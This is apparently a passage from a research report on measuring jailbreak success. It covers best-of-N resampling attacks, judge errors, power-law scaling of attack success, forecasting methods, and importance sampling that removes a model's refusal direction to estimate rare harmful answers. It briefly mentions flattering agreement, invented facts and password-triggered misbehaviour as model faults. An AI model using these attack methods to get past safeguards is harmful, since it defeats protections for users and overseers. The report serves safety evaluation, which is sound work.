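In the Fable 5.1 tests, a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests passed many of the prompts to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger Shade's successes came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The figure in the table is therefore accurate for the product as people would use it, but a poor guide to Fable 5.1's own resistance.

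A defence can also sharply reduce an attacker's success rate per attempt and still fail against repeated attempts. Filters for injected instructions cut the stronger Shade's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. A system would need a failure rate of about 0.35% per attempt to have an even chance of withstanding 200 independent attempts on one scenario.

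### When the judge is wrong

All of this depends on the judge correctly recognising a success, and repetition magnifies the judge's mistakes in the same way as the model's. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its harmless ones. If those errors are independent, the judge will report a success on about 0.1% of requests after one attempt at each, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000.

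If each attempt at a request elicits a harmful answer with probability p, and the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, both small, then the chance that the judge flags at least one answer in N attempts is about 1 − e^(−N(p + f)). This depends only on the sum of p and f, so when p is much smaller than f, counting flagged requests can't reveal the true rate, however many attempts the tester makes. To keep false successes below 5% of requests at 10,000 attempts each, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless answer in 195,000.

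The resampling experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers assessed Llama 2-7B's answers to the 50 unchanged requests in four ways:

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Absence of listed refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Larger model with detailed scoring instructions | 50% |
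| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase check can misjudge readable answers as well as incoherent ones. In another part of the study, attacks that translated requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under the refusal-phrase check and 2.7% when the larger model judged the answers. The researchers read 50 of the answers from a model called Vicuna, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

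Choosing the best of many answers makes such mistakes more likely to matter. The larger model scored every answer to a request and kept the highest score, so one badly misjudged answer in 100 was enough to produce a false success. Testing a judge on a random sample of answers may miss this, because the result depends on the highest-scoring answer.

Even the lowest figure supports the idea that persistence helps. When the researchers asked for one answer to each unchanged request, the attack success rate on Llama 2-7B was zero under all three automated methods. The rise to about 42% after 100 tries is large, although the manual review relied on one person's judgement and the model is old and small. The settings also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so the harmful answers didn't depend on them.

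Judge errors are unlikely to explain most of Angell and colleagues' results either. Only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B produced a flagged answer in 10,000 samples. If all of those flags had been false and equally likely on every request, the judge's error rate would have been about one in 50,000. Random errors at that rate couldn't have produced the 74.0% measured for Llama-3.1-8B. This calculation can't rule out that the judge made more mistakes with Llama's style of answer or repeatedly misjudged answers to certain requests.

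Hughes and colleagues took more direct precautions. Their program ignored several kinds of answers, including very short ones and those that merely restated the request, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. These checks kept most false successes out of the 78% result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They may also have made the attack look weaker than it was, because the program stopped at the first flagged answer. If a researcher then rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure, even though further attempts might have succeeded.

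Hughes and colleagues also counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. The 78% therefore measures how often the model's refusals failed, which is broader than how often its answers would enable serious harm. However, they describe most of the successful answers as comprehensive.

The measured success rate can still differ between two reasonable judges. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 1,000 randomly varied attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 92.6% and 88.6%. These gaps are much smaller than the one between the refusal-phrase check and a careful reading, but a ten-point difference can change which of two models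 looks safer.

Prompt injection tests can avoid some of this uncertainty when success means that an agent took a specific action. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, a program checks inside the test environment whether the injected instruction succeeded. This is easier to determine than whether a long answer contains useful harmful information.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

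An attack that is weaker than another after one attempt can be stronger after 50. Suppose attack A always works on 30% of requests and never on the others, while attack B has a 5% chance of working on each attempt at any request. After one attempt per request, A has succeeded on 30% of requests and B on 5%. After about seven, their success rates are about equal. After 50, A is still at 30% and B has reached 92%. The ranking of two models facing the same attack can reverse in the same way.

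Feng and colleagues compared random changes to how a request is typed with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes other models comply. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt, but the random changes had the higher rate by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A company that tested each attack once would have focused on ADV-LLM, even though the random changes would succeed more often for attackers who could automate their attempts.

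In the resampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times. The order reversed after 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 samples Llama did clearly worse. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

The stronger Shade attacker also reversed the ranking of two models, with the number of attempts held constant. Against the older version, Opus 5 failed on 2.68% of attempts and Fable 5.1 on 9.26%. Against the stronger version, Opus 5 failed on 90.93% and Fable 5.1 on 56.87%. A ranking can therefore depend on the attacker's skill as well as persistence.

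Other apparent reversals are harder to interpret. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that rewrote requests with one based on fictional scenarios. The rewriting attack won by 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the fictional one only a single answer. It lost by 16% to 66% when both were allowed at most five. But the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not account for the whole change.

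In the data from Hughes and colleagues, attacks had succeeded on 75.2% of requests for Claude 3 Opus and 74.6% for GPT-4o-mini after 250 attempts. After 500, the order had reversed, with 80.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 80.6% for GPT-4o-mini. With 159 requests, each gap is about one request or less. Part of the later slowdown for Claude 3 Opus also came from human reviewers rejecting answers that had already stopped the program, so the reversal is probably too small to mean anything.

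## Why does attack success grow roughly as a power law in the number of attempts?

The success rates that Hughes and colleagues measured for randomly varied requests follow a simple pattern, which becomes visible after taking the natural logarithm of each rate and dropping the minus sign. A success rate of 100% becomes 0, and lower rates become larger numbers:

| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
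|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the number by about 1.9 for Claude, 2.4 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Gemini. A relation of this kind, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, is a power law. Hughes and colleagues write it as

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

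where ASR@N is the attack success rate after N attempts per request, and a and b are constants that they fit separately for each model. The constant a sets the starting level, and b sets how quickly the number falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line with slope −b.

Once attacks have succeeded on most requests, −log(ASR) is almost the same as 1 − ASR, the share of requests on which no attempt has worked yet. For GPT-4o after 10,000 attempts, the two numbers are 0.12 and 0.113. At that stage, this share also falls as a power of N.

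Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the same formula to these data and found values of b from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Halving −log(ASR) takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or about 15 times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro and four for GPT-4o mini.

A law like this would let a developer predict the result of a large test from a small one. Hughes and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts per request and predicting the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions missed by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). They were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often.

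Hughes and colleagues also suggest that the attack might eventually succeed on any request. The fit isn't evidence for this, because the formula approaches 100% whatever values a and b take. Using it means assuming that no request is immune.

### Why a power law is surprising

The probability that a single request is still unbroken after N independent attempts is (1 − p)^N, where p is the attack's success rate per attempt on that request, averaged over all the random wordings the attacker's program might produce. This probability falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. If p is 1%, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts it from 37% to 0.004%, whereas the share of requests still unbroken for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 59% to 37% over the same range.

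To solve this puzzle, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each of the 159 requests separately. They found the expected exponential curves, even though the average over all requests followed a power law. They found the same pattern when small models called Pythia made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems.

The evidence for individual curves is better for the mathematics problems, because the models attempted each one 10,000 times. The attack program stopped soon after its first success on a request, so its data reveal little about that request's exact success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attack attempts were therefore not fully independent, but they regard this as a minor correction.

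### A long tail of resistant requests

The average of many exponential curves need not be exponential. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 10 chance of success per attempt on half of all requests, 1 in 100 on a quarter, 1 in 1,000 on an eighth, and so on without end. After 10 attempts at each request, the attack has still not succeeded on 65% of them. After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, that share falls to 33%, 16% and 8%.

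Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks most of one more group and leaves the harder groups almost untouched. Because each group is half the size of the one before, the unbroken share halves each time. This share therefore follows a power law with b at about 0.3, even though each individual request has an exponential curve. Most early successes come from the easy groups. Once those are broken, progress depends on how many very resistant requests there are.

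Schaeffer and colleagues make this precise by describing how densely the requests' success rates are packed at each value of p. If f(p) is that density, the unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over all requests:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When N is large, requests with p well above 1/N have almost all succeeded, so only the left tail matters, the part of the distribution nearest zero. Suppose the density there has the form f(p) ≈ Cp^(b−1), with C and b both positive. For small p, (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np then gives

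1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = CN^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = CΓ(b) N^(−b)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which is constant for a given b. The unbroken share therefore falls as N^(−b), and so does −log(ASR).

Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result and, under mild technical conditions, its converse. If −log(ASR) follows a power law at large N, the density of success rates near zero must have the form p^(b−1). The exponent in the attack curve and the shape of the tail therefore determine each other.

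The exponent b also describes the tail, where the share of requests with a success rate below some small value x is proportional to x^b. If b is 0.3, lowering x tenfold halves that share. If b is 1, success rates are spread evenly near zero, and each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests tenfold. A smaller b means that more requests are extremely resistant and the attacker progresses more slowly.

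Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why requests have such a tail. The first is that people who design test sets deliberately include a wide range of difficulty, and the second is that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. If the first is right, b depends on the test set as well as the model, and the success rate of an attacker whose requests come from a different source could follow a different curve.

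Llama 3 8B was the only model whose −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of extremely resistant requests. Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of only 94% for this model, probably because human reviewers rejected some answers that the automatic judge had accepted.

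Whatever the curve's earlier shape, the unbroken share of any finite set of requests eventually falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N, unless some requests are immune. For example, if the hardest of 159 requests has a success rate of one in 500 per attempt, it will eventually be almost the only one left, and the unbroken share will then be about (1 − 1/500)^N divided by 159.

### A worked example

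Feng and colleagues turn the tail argument into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success rate p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on values between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). When p is near zero, (1 − p)^(β−1) is almost 1, so the density approximately follows the earlier power-law form with b equal to α. The distribution's mean is α/(α + β).

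With this distribution, the integral for the unbroken share has an exact solution:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives the power law. The full expression is also equal to a product of N simple fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails on a request for which all earlier attempts have failed. After j failed attempts, the average success rate among the unbroken requests is therefore α/(α + β + j). With α at 0.3 and β at 30, this rate starts at 1% and falls to 0.23% after 100 failures and 0.029% after 1,000. It falls because the easier requests have been broken and have left the group, not because any request has become harder.

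The next table compares this example with a population in which every request has a success rate of exactly 1%, so the average is the same.

| Attempts per request | Success rate, Beta(0.3, 30) | Success rate, every request at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 35.8% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 65.5% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 82.6% | practically 100% |

In the Beta example, the share of requests still unbroken falls from 34.5% at 1,000 attempts to 17.4% at 10,000. Halving it again takes another tenfold increase, to 100,000, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. Breaking 99% of the requests would take about 140 million attempts at each, whereas 459 would be enough if every request had the same success rate per attempt.

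### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If we estimate each request's success rate from a short test and put it into the formula for repeated attempts, we wrongly predict that requests with no successes in the test will never succeed, because their estimated rate is zero. In the Beta example, 64% of requests have no success in the first 100 attempts, but 46% of those would succeed by the 1,000th.

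SABER uses the whole pattern of successes in the short test to estimate α. The most accurate version then starts from the measured success rate after n attempts and extends the curve to N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this on the 159 requests, using all 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66. For random typing changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the measured rate under one judge was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

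The formula can also be inverted to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case, Feng and colleagues predicted that reaching 95% would take 466 attempts, and the measured number was 484. Two other predictions missed by 12% and 19%. When α is smaller, the attacker needs more attempts to raise the success rate from its measured level. Feng and colleagues describe this effect backwards in their comment on the formula.

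The method doesn't need many requests. The average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.1 with 80 requests and to 2.9 with 40. But the fitted values apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests used to fit them, and these tests extend the curve only tenfold.

Nine of the 12 forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Hughes and colleagues also reported underestimates for the most vulnerable models. Together, these errors suggest that success may grow somewhat faster than a power law. Researchers proposed competing explanations in 2026.

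### Exponential growth when every request is vulnerable

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain resampling with an attack that adds specially constructed text to each request. They call this prompt injection, although the attacker adds the text to their own request rather than hiding it in something an agent will read. With plain resampling, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded followed the familiar power law in the number of attempts, but with strong injected text it fell exponentially.

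Their explanation concerns the most resistant requests. For a power law to continue indefinitely, there must be requests with success rates arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose instead that the attack gives every request a success rate of at least m. We can write 1 − p as (1 − m)(1 − q), where q measures how far the request's success rate lies above this minimum. The first factor is the same for every request, so it comes out of the average:

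1 − ASR@N = (1 − m)^N × average of (1 − q)^N

If q has a power-law tail near zero, the second part still falls as N^(−b). The first part, which is exponential, has little effect while N is far below 1/m but dominates once N is well above 1/m. Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

In their experiments, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B under attack bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed approximately straight. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. To explain how injected text could have this effect, they built a simplified mathematical model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In this mathematical model, some requests remain almost perfectly safe when the injected text is weak, but unsafe answers become possible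 for every request when it is strong.

Judge errors could produce the same bend. If the judge wrongly counts a constant fraction of answers as successful attacks, every request appears to have a minimum success rate, even one that is immune to attack. Halder and colleagues used the same small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge with and without injected text, so a constant error rate can't explain the difference between the two. Judge errors could still explain part of the difference if injected text leads to strange answers that the judge misreads more often.

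### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that attack success never followed a true power law, even without injected text. In this account, the model must get over a barrier before it gives a harmful answer. For one wording of a request, the chance that one answer is harmful is

p = e^(−A − H/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, H is an extra barrier that changes at random with each rewording, and T is the temperature setting. A varies between requests along a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

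Averaging over the possible wordings gives each request an overall success rate. The logarithm of that rate also roughly follows a bell curve, so the rate itself is approximately log-normal. A log-normal distribution has a thinner left tail than any power law. In a power-law tail with b at 0.3, each tenfold drop in the threshold halves the number of requests below it, whereas in a log-normal tail the fraction that remains shrinks with each drop. Very resistant requests therefore run out sooner, and the attack curve has no fixed exponent. Its slope on logarithmic scales keeps getting steeper, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

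This doesn't contradict the theorem by Schaeffer and colleagues, which states what follows if the tail has a power-law shape. The disagreement is about whether real tails have that shape. Counting successful attacks can't resolve this, because the lowest success rates are too small to measure that way.

Biroli tested the idea on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using up to 400 harmful requests. He made most of the variations by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, but a check that changed how requests were typed also supported the idea. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

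A rising exponent alone doesn't rule out a Beta distribution, because the power law holds only at large N. In the Beta(0.3, 30) example, the slope rises from 0.02 after two attempts to 0.23 after 100, then levels off at 0.3. The exponent in Biroli's data doesn't level off, which is evidence against a fixed exponent.

The barrier model also made better forecasts than the Beta distribution of Feng and colleagues. Biroli fitted the barrier model to results from up to 100 variations of each request and used it to predict the unbroken share after up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those based on the Beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is a harder test than the original SABER experiments because it extends the curve a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

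Because the formula includes temperature, Biroli could also predict success rates at temperatures not used in the fit. In the model, only the random barrier H depends on temperature. Its predictions had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than predictions in which the whole barrier changed with temperature. This supports the separation into two barriers, but it isn't direct evidence about the shape of the tail.

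Biroli instead attributes the exponential growth that Halder and colleagues report to the limited number of requests tested. Any limited set has a hardest request, and once the others have succeeded, that one request makes the curve exponential. To check this, Biroli drew smaller sets at random from the 400 requests. Each set followed the predicted curve until its hardest request made the curve exponential, which happened later in larger sets. If the attack gave every possible request some minimum success rate, the curves for all sufficiently large sets should become exponential at about the same number of attempts.

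The check shows that a small test set can produce an exponential turn. It doesn't show that this happened in the experiments by Halder and colleagues, because Biroli's attack didn't use strong injected text. Repeating the check with such text would test their explanation more fairly.

Biroli's results also depend heavily on which automatic judge labels the answers. Granite flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as harmful, while HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3% of the same set. When people reviewed a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. With Granite's labels, the hardest request for Qwen2.5-3B began to dominate after about 100 attempts. With HarmBench's labels, this hadn't happened by 10,000 attempts, and the barrier model predicts it at about 20,000.

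A shift to exponential scaling at 100 attempts could therefore be mostly an artifact of the judge. The evidence for a rising exponent is stronger, because the exponent rose under both judges. The barrier model also forecast better than the Beta distribution, whether Biroli used either judge's labels alone or counted only answers that both judges had flagged.

### Measuring computation instead of attempts

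Some researchers measure success against the computation an attacker uses, so they can compare very different attacks on one scale. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, did this for four kinds of attack, including sampling many attempts and keeping the best. They fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. In its usual form, success is L(1 − e^(−cx)), where x is the amount of computation, L is the ceiling and c sets how quickly the curve approaches it.

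*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses a different curve for attacks on language models that perform classification tasks. On this curve, the odds of a successful attack are proportional to a power of the computation used. Once attacks rarely fail, their failure rate falls as a power law, so the success rate approaches 100% rather than levelling off below it.

These fits don't directly contradict the ones based on attempts. If every attempt uses the same amount of computation, total computation is proportional to N and the curves are comparable. But several of the attacks that Wang and colleagues studied use earlier results to improve later attempts. The success rate of such an attack can rise quickly and then level off because the attack has stopped finding improvements, even if random variation would still raise it. Wang and colleagues also found that misinformation was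 generally easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content, so a curve that combines both kinds of request may not show how each behaves separately.

### What the curves imply for a million attempts

Curves that look the same in an ordinary test can lead to very different conclusions about a determined attacker. The table below shows four hypothetical cases that almost agree up to 1,000 attempts per request. The power law is the Beta(0.3, 30) example. Another case adds a minimum success rate of one in 100,000 to the same tail. The log-normal and saturating curves are fitted to the Beta example at 100 and 1,000 attempts. Each cell gives the share of requests still unbroken.

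| Curve | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | Attempts needed to break 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 64% | 34% | 17% | 8.7% | 4.4% | about 140 million |
| Log-normal tail | 64% | 34% | 12% | 2.5% | 0.3% | about 300,000 |
| Minimum success rate | 64% | 34% | 16% | 3.2% | 0.0002% | about 200,000 |
| Saturating exponential | 64% | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% | never |

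The saturating curve is the easiest to rule out for attacks that make random changes, because the success rate against all three models in the table of logarithms kept rising between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. It could still level off at a higher value, since a few requests that never succeed, out of 159, would hardly affect the curve until most of the others had succeeded.

At 10,000 attempts, the power law predicts that about 28 of 159 requests remain unbroken, and the log-normal tail predicts about 19. This gap of five percentage points is no larger than some of the differences Feng and colleagues found between judges. At 100,000 attempts, the predictions are 14 and four, so extending the original experiment tenfold could probably separate the two accounts, if people checked the successes. This would take less than ten times as many attempts in total, because only the unbroken requests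 need more.

The log-normal tail and the minimum success rate would still be hard to tell apart at that point, because they would leave four and five requests unbroken, respectively. Separating them takes more requests as well as more attempts. With 10,000 requests and a million attempts at each, the log-normal tail would leave about 30 unbroken, while a minimum success rate of one in 100,000 would almost certainly leave none.

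## How can a failure too rare to appear in ordinary tests be measured?

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to ask a model many questions and count the bad answers. Even if there are none, the test puts an upper limit on the rate. A failure with rate p has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3/p independent queries. So if n such queries produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

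If 1,000 test answers contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which still allows for three million failures per billion queries. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample with no failures can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

A single failure in the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the judge recognises only half of all failures, the limit is 6/n even when the test records none.

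Bringing the limit down to one in a million takes three million answers without a failure. ChatGPT handles that many messages in about a minute and a half, so a large company could generate the answers. The harder tasks are finding three million queries that resemble real use, judging the answers reliably and repeating the test after each change to the model.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

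Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target for software that keeps an aircraft flying is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish such rates. They also rejected running several separately written programs side by side as a solution, because nobody could show that the programs would fail independently.

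*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for someone with no strong prior opinion about the failure rate, a period without failures gives only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also have none. A simple version of the calculation treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m trials all succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 answers without a failure, the chance of getting through a day of three billion messages without one is about one in three million. A more confident forecast needs evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

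In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

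Language models have an advantage over cars in testing, because thousands of copies can take a test at once. But a mile of road is a fairly stable unit, whereas the mix of queries changes with each new use, and some users look for queries that fail. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows the term "operational profile" from reliability engineering for the mix of tasks a model meets in practice, and defines the model's reliability only relative to that mix.

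### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling gets round the shortage of failures by drawing answers from a different source, one that fails often, and then correcting for the difference. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request once in 100,000 answers. A tester modifies the model so that it complies once in ten answers, and suppose that only the decision to comply changes, not the wording of what follows. The estimate then takes four steps:

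1. Draw 100 answers from the modified model. About ten of them are failures.
2. Calculate how likely each failing answer is under both models. Each is 10,000 times less likely under the original, so it gets a weight of 1/10,000.
3. Add up the weights of the failures, which gives 10 × 1/10,000, or 1/1,000.
4. Divide by the number of draws. The result is 1/100,000, the original model's failure rate.

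The number of failures in step 1 varies by chance, typically between seven and 13, so the estimate is usually within about 30% of the truth. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.1 million answers to reach the same accuracy, and 100 direct answers would have only a 0.1% chance of containing any failures.

In general, if p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the original and modified models, and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N draws is

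(1/N) × the sum of h(y) × p(y)/q(y)

This gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, because the modified model produces y with probability q(y), which cancels the q(y) in the weight. The only condition is that the modified model can produce every failure the original can. Both probabilities are products with one factor per token, so the weight is too. In a long answer, small differences at each token can multiply into enormous weights.

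An estimate can be correct on average and still be wrong in almost every individual test. Suppose the failures in the example come in two equally common kinds, each with a probability of one in 200,000. The modification makes kind A happen 10% of the time but makes kind B rarer, at one in a million. In 9,999 out of 10,000 tests of 100 draws, B never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single B failure has a weight of 5, which raises the estimate to 5%, or 5,000 times the true rate. If B made up 99% of the original model's failures, almost every test would underestimate the rate a hundredfold.

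Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the modified model fails with probability r, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is large when failures are still scarce. In the second, χ² measures how much the modified model changes the proportions of different failures, and it is zero if all of them become more common by the same factor. With only kind A in the example, χ² is zero and the standard error is about 30% of the true rate. With both kinds, χ² is about 25,000 and the standard error is about 50 times the true rate. A tester wouldn't notice, because the ten or so failures in a typical test would all be of kind A and have identical weights. The usual check measures how much the observed weights vary, so it can't detect failures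 that didn't appear in the test.

### Searching for prompts that trigger a failure

Wu and Hilton began this line of work for language models with a deliberately simple problem. They asked how often a random prompt would make the model choose one particular token next. The prompts were random strings of a given type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They set the temperature to zero, so the probability comes from the choice of prompt rather than from varying answers to one prompt.

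The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, small enough to run on more than four billion random prompts of each type. Those runs gave reliable true rates for tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Each method then estimated these rates using only 65,536 runs of the model.

The importance sampling methods shifted the random prompts towards ones that triggered the target token. To do this, they used the model's gradients, which show how changing each word of the prompt would affect that token's score. The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the token's probability without searching for a prompt that triggers it. One version records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about four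 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. Importance sampling was more accurate overall.

But the search has to find at least one prompt that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. A search would have the same difficulty with a model that misbehaved only after a secret password.

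*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens the search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with these zeros by fitting a correction to the known true rates, which a tester wouldn't have for a real, unknown failure. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts it recombines are not independent.

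Parulekar and Liu's method works through increasingly rare patterns of internal activity. It beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more heavily is sensible for a catastrophic failure, although a method that always gave a high estimate would be useless for deciding which model to release.

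*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmarks on which models now make few mistakes, choosing which inputs to test. Its program learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, draws more of them and reweights the results. For models that fail on between one question in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the reported standard errors are about 1% of the estimated failure rate. These failure rates are ten to a hundred times higher than the 99.999% reliability in the title would allow.

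### Turning down a model's refusals

Angell and colleagues estimate a fixed request's elicitation probability across the model's possible answers. To build a modified model, they first compare the original model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The average difference gives a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that accompanies refusing. Removing part of that pattern while the model writes makes it comply more often, without retraining.

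Removing too much would make the answers unlike anything the original model would write, and the weights would become erratic. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the modified model's token probabilities with the original's at every step, and they let the modified model write only the opening of the answer before the original takes over. Tokens written by the original have the same probability under both models, so they leave the weight unchanged. The blending also guarantees that no failure becomes impossible, but a weight could still reach about a million with an equal blend over 20 tokens.

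The tester must choose how much of the refusal pattern to remove, how much to blend and when to switch. Angell and colleagues collect answers under many random settings, weight the harmful answers, and pick the setting most likely to have produced them. They choose the setting using a tenth of the requests, then use it for all the requests.

For the 313 harmful requests in the resampling experiment, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, two faults that ordinary questions can bring out. For both, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer fault.

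The direct samples provide only a rough check on estimates for rare failures. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so it can't confirm the method's lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

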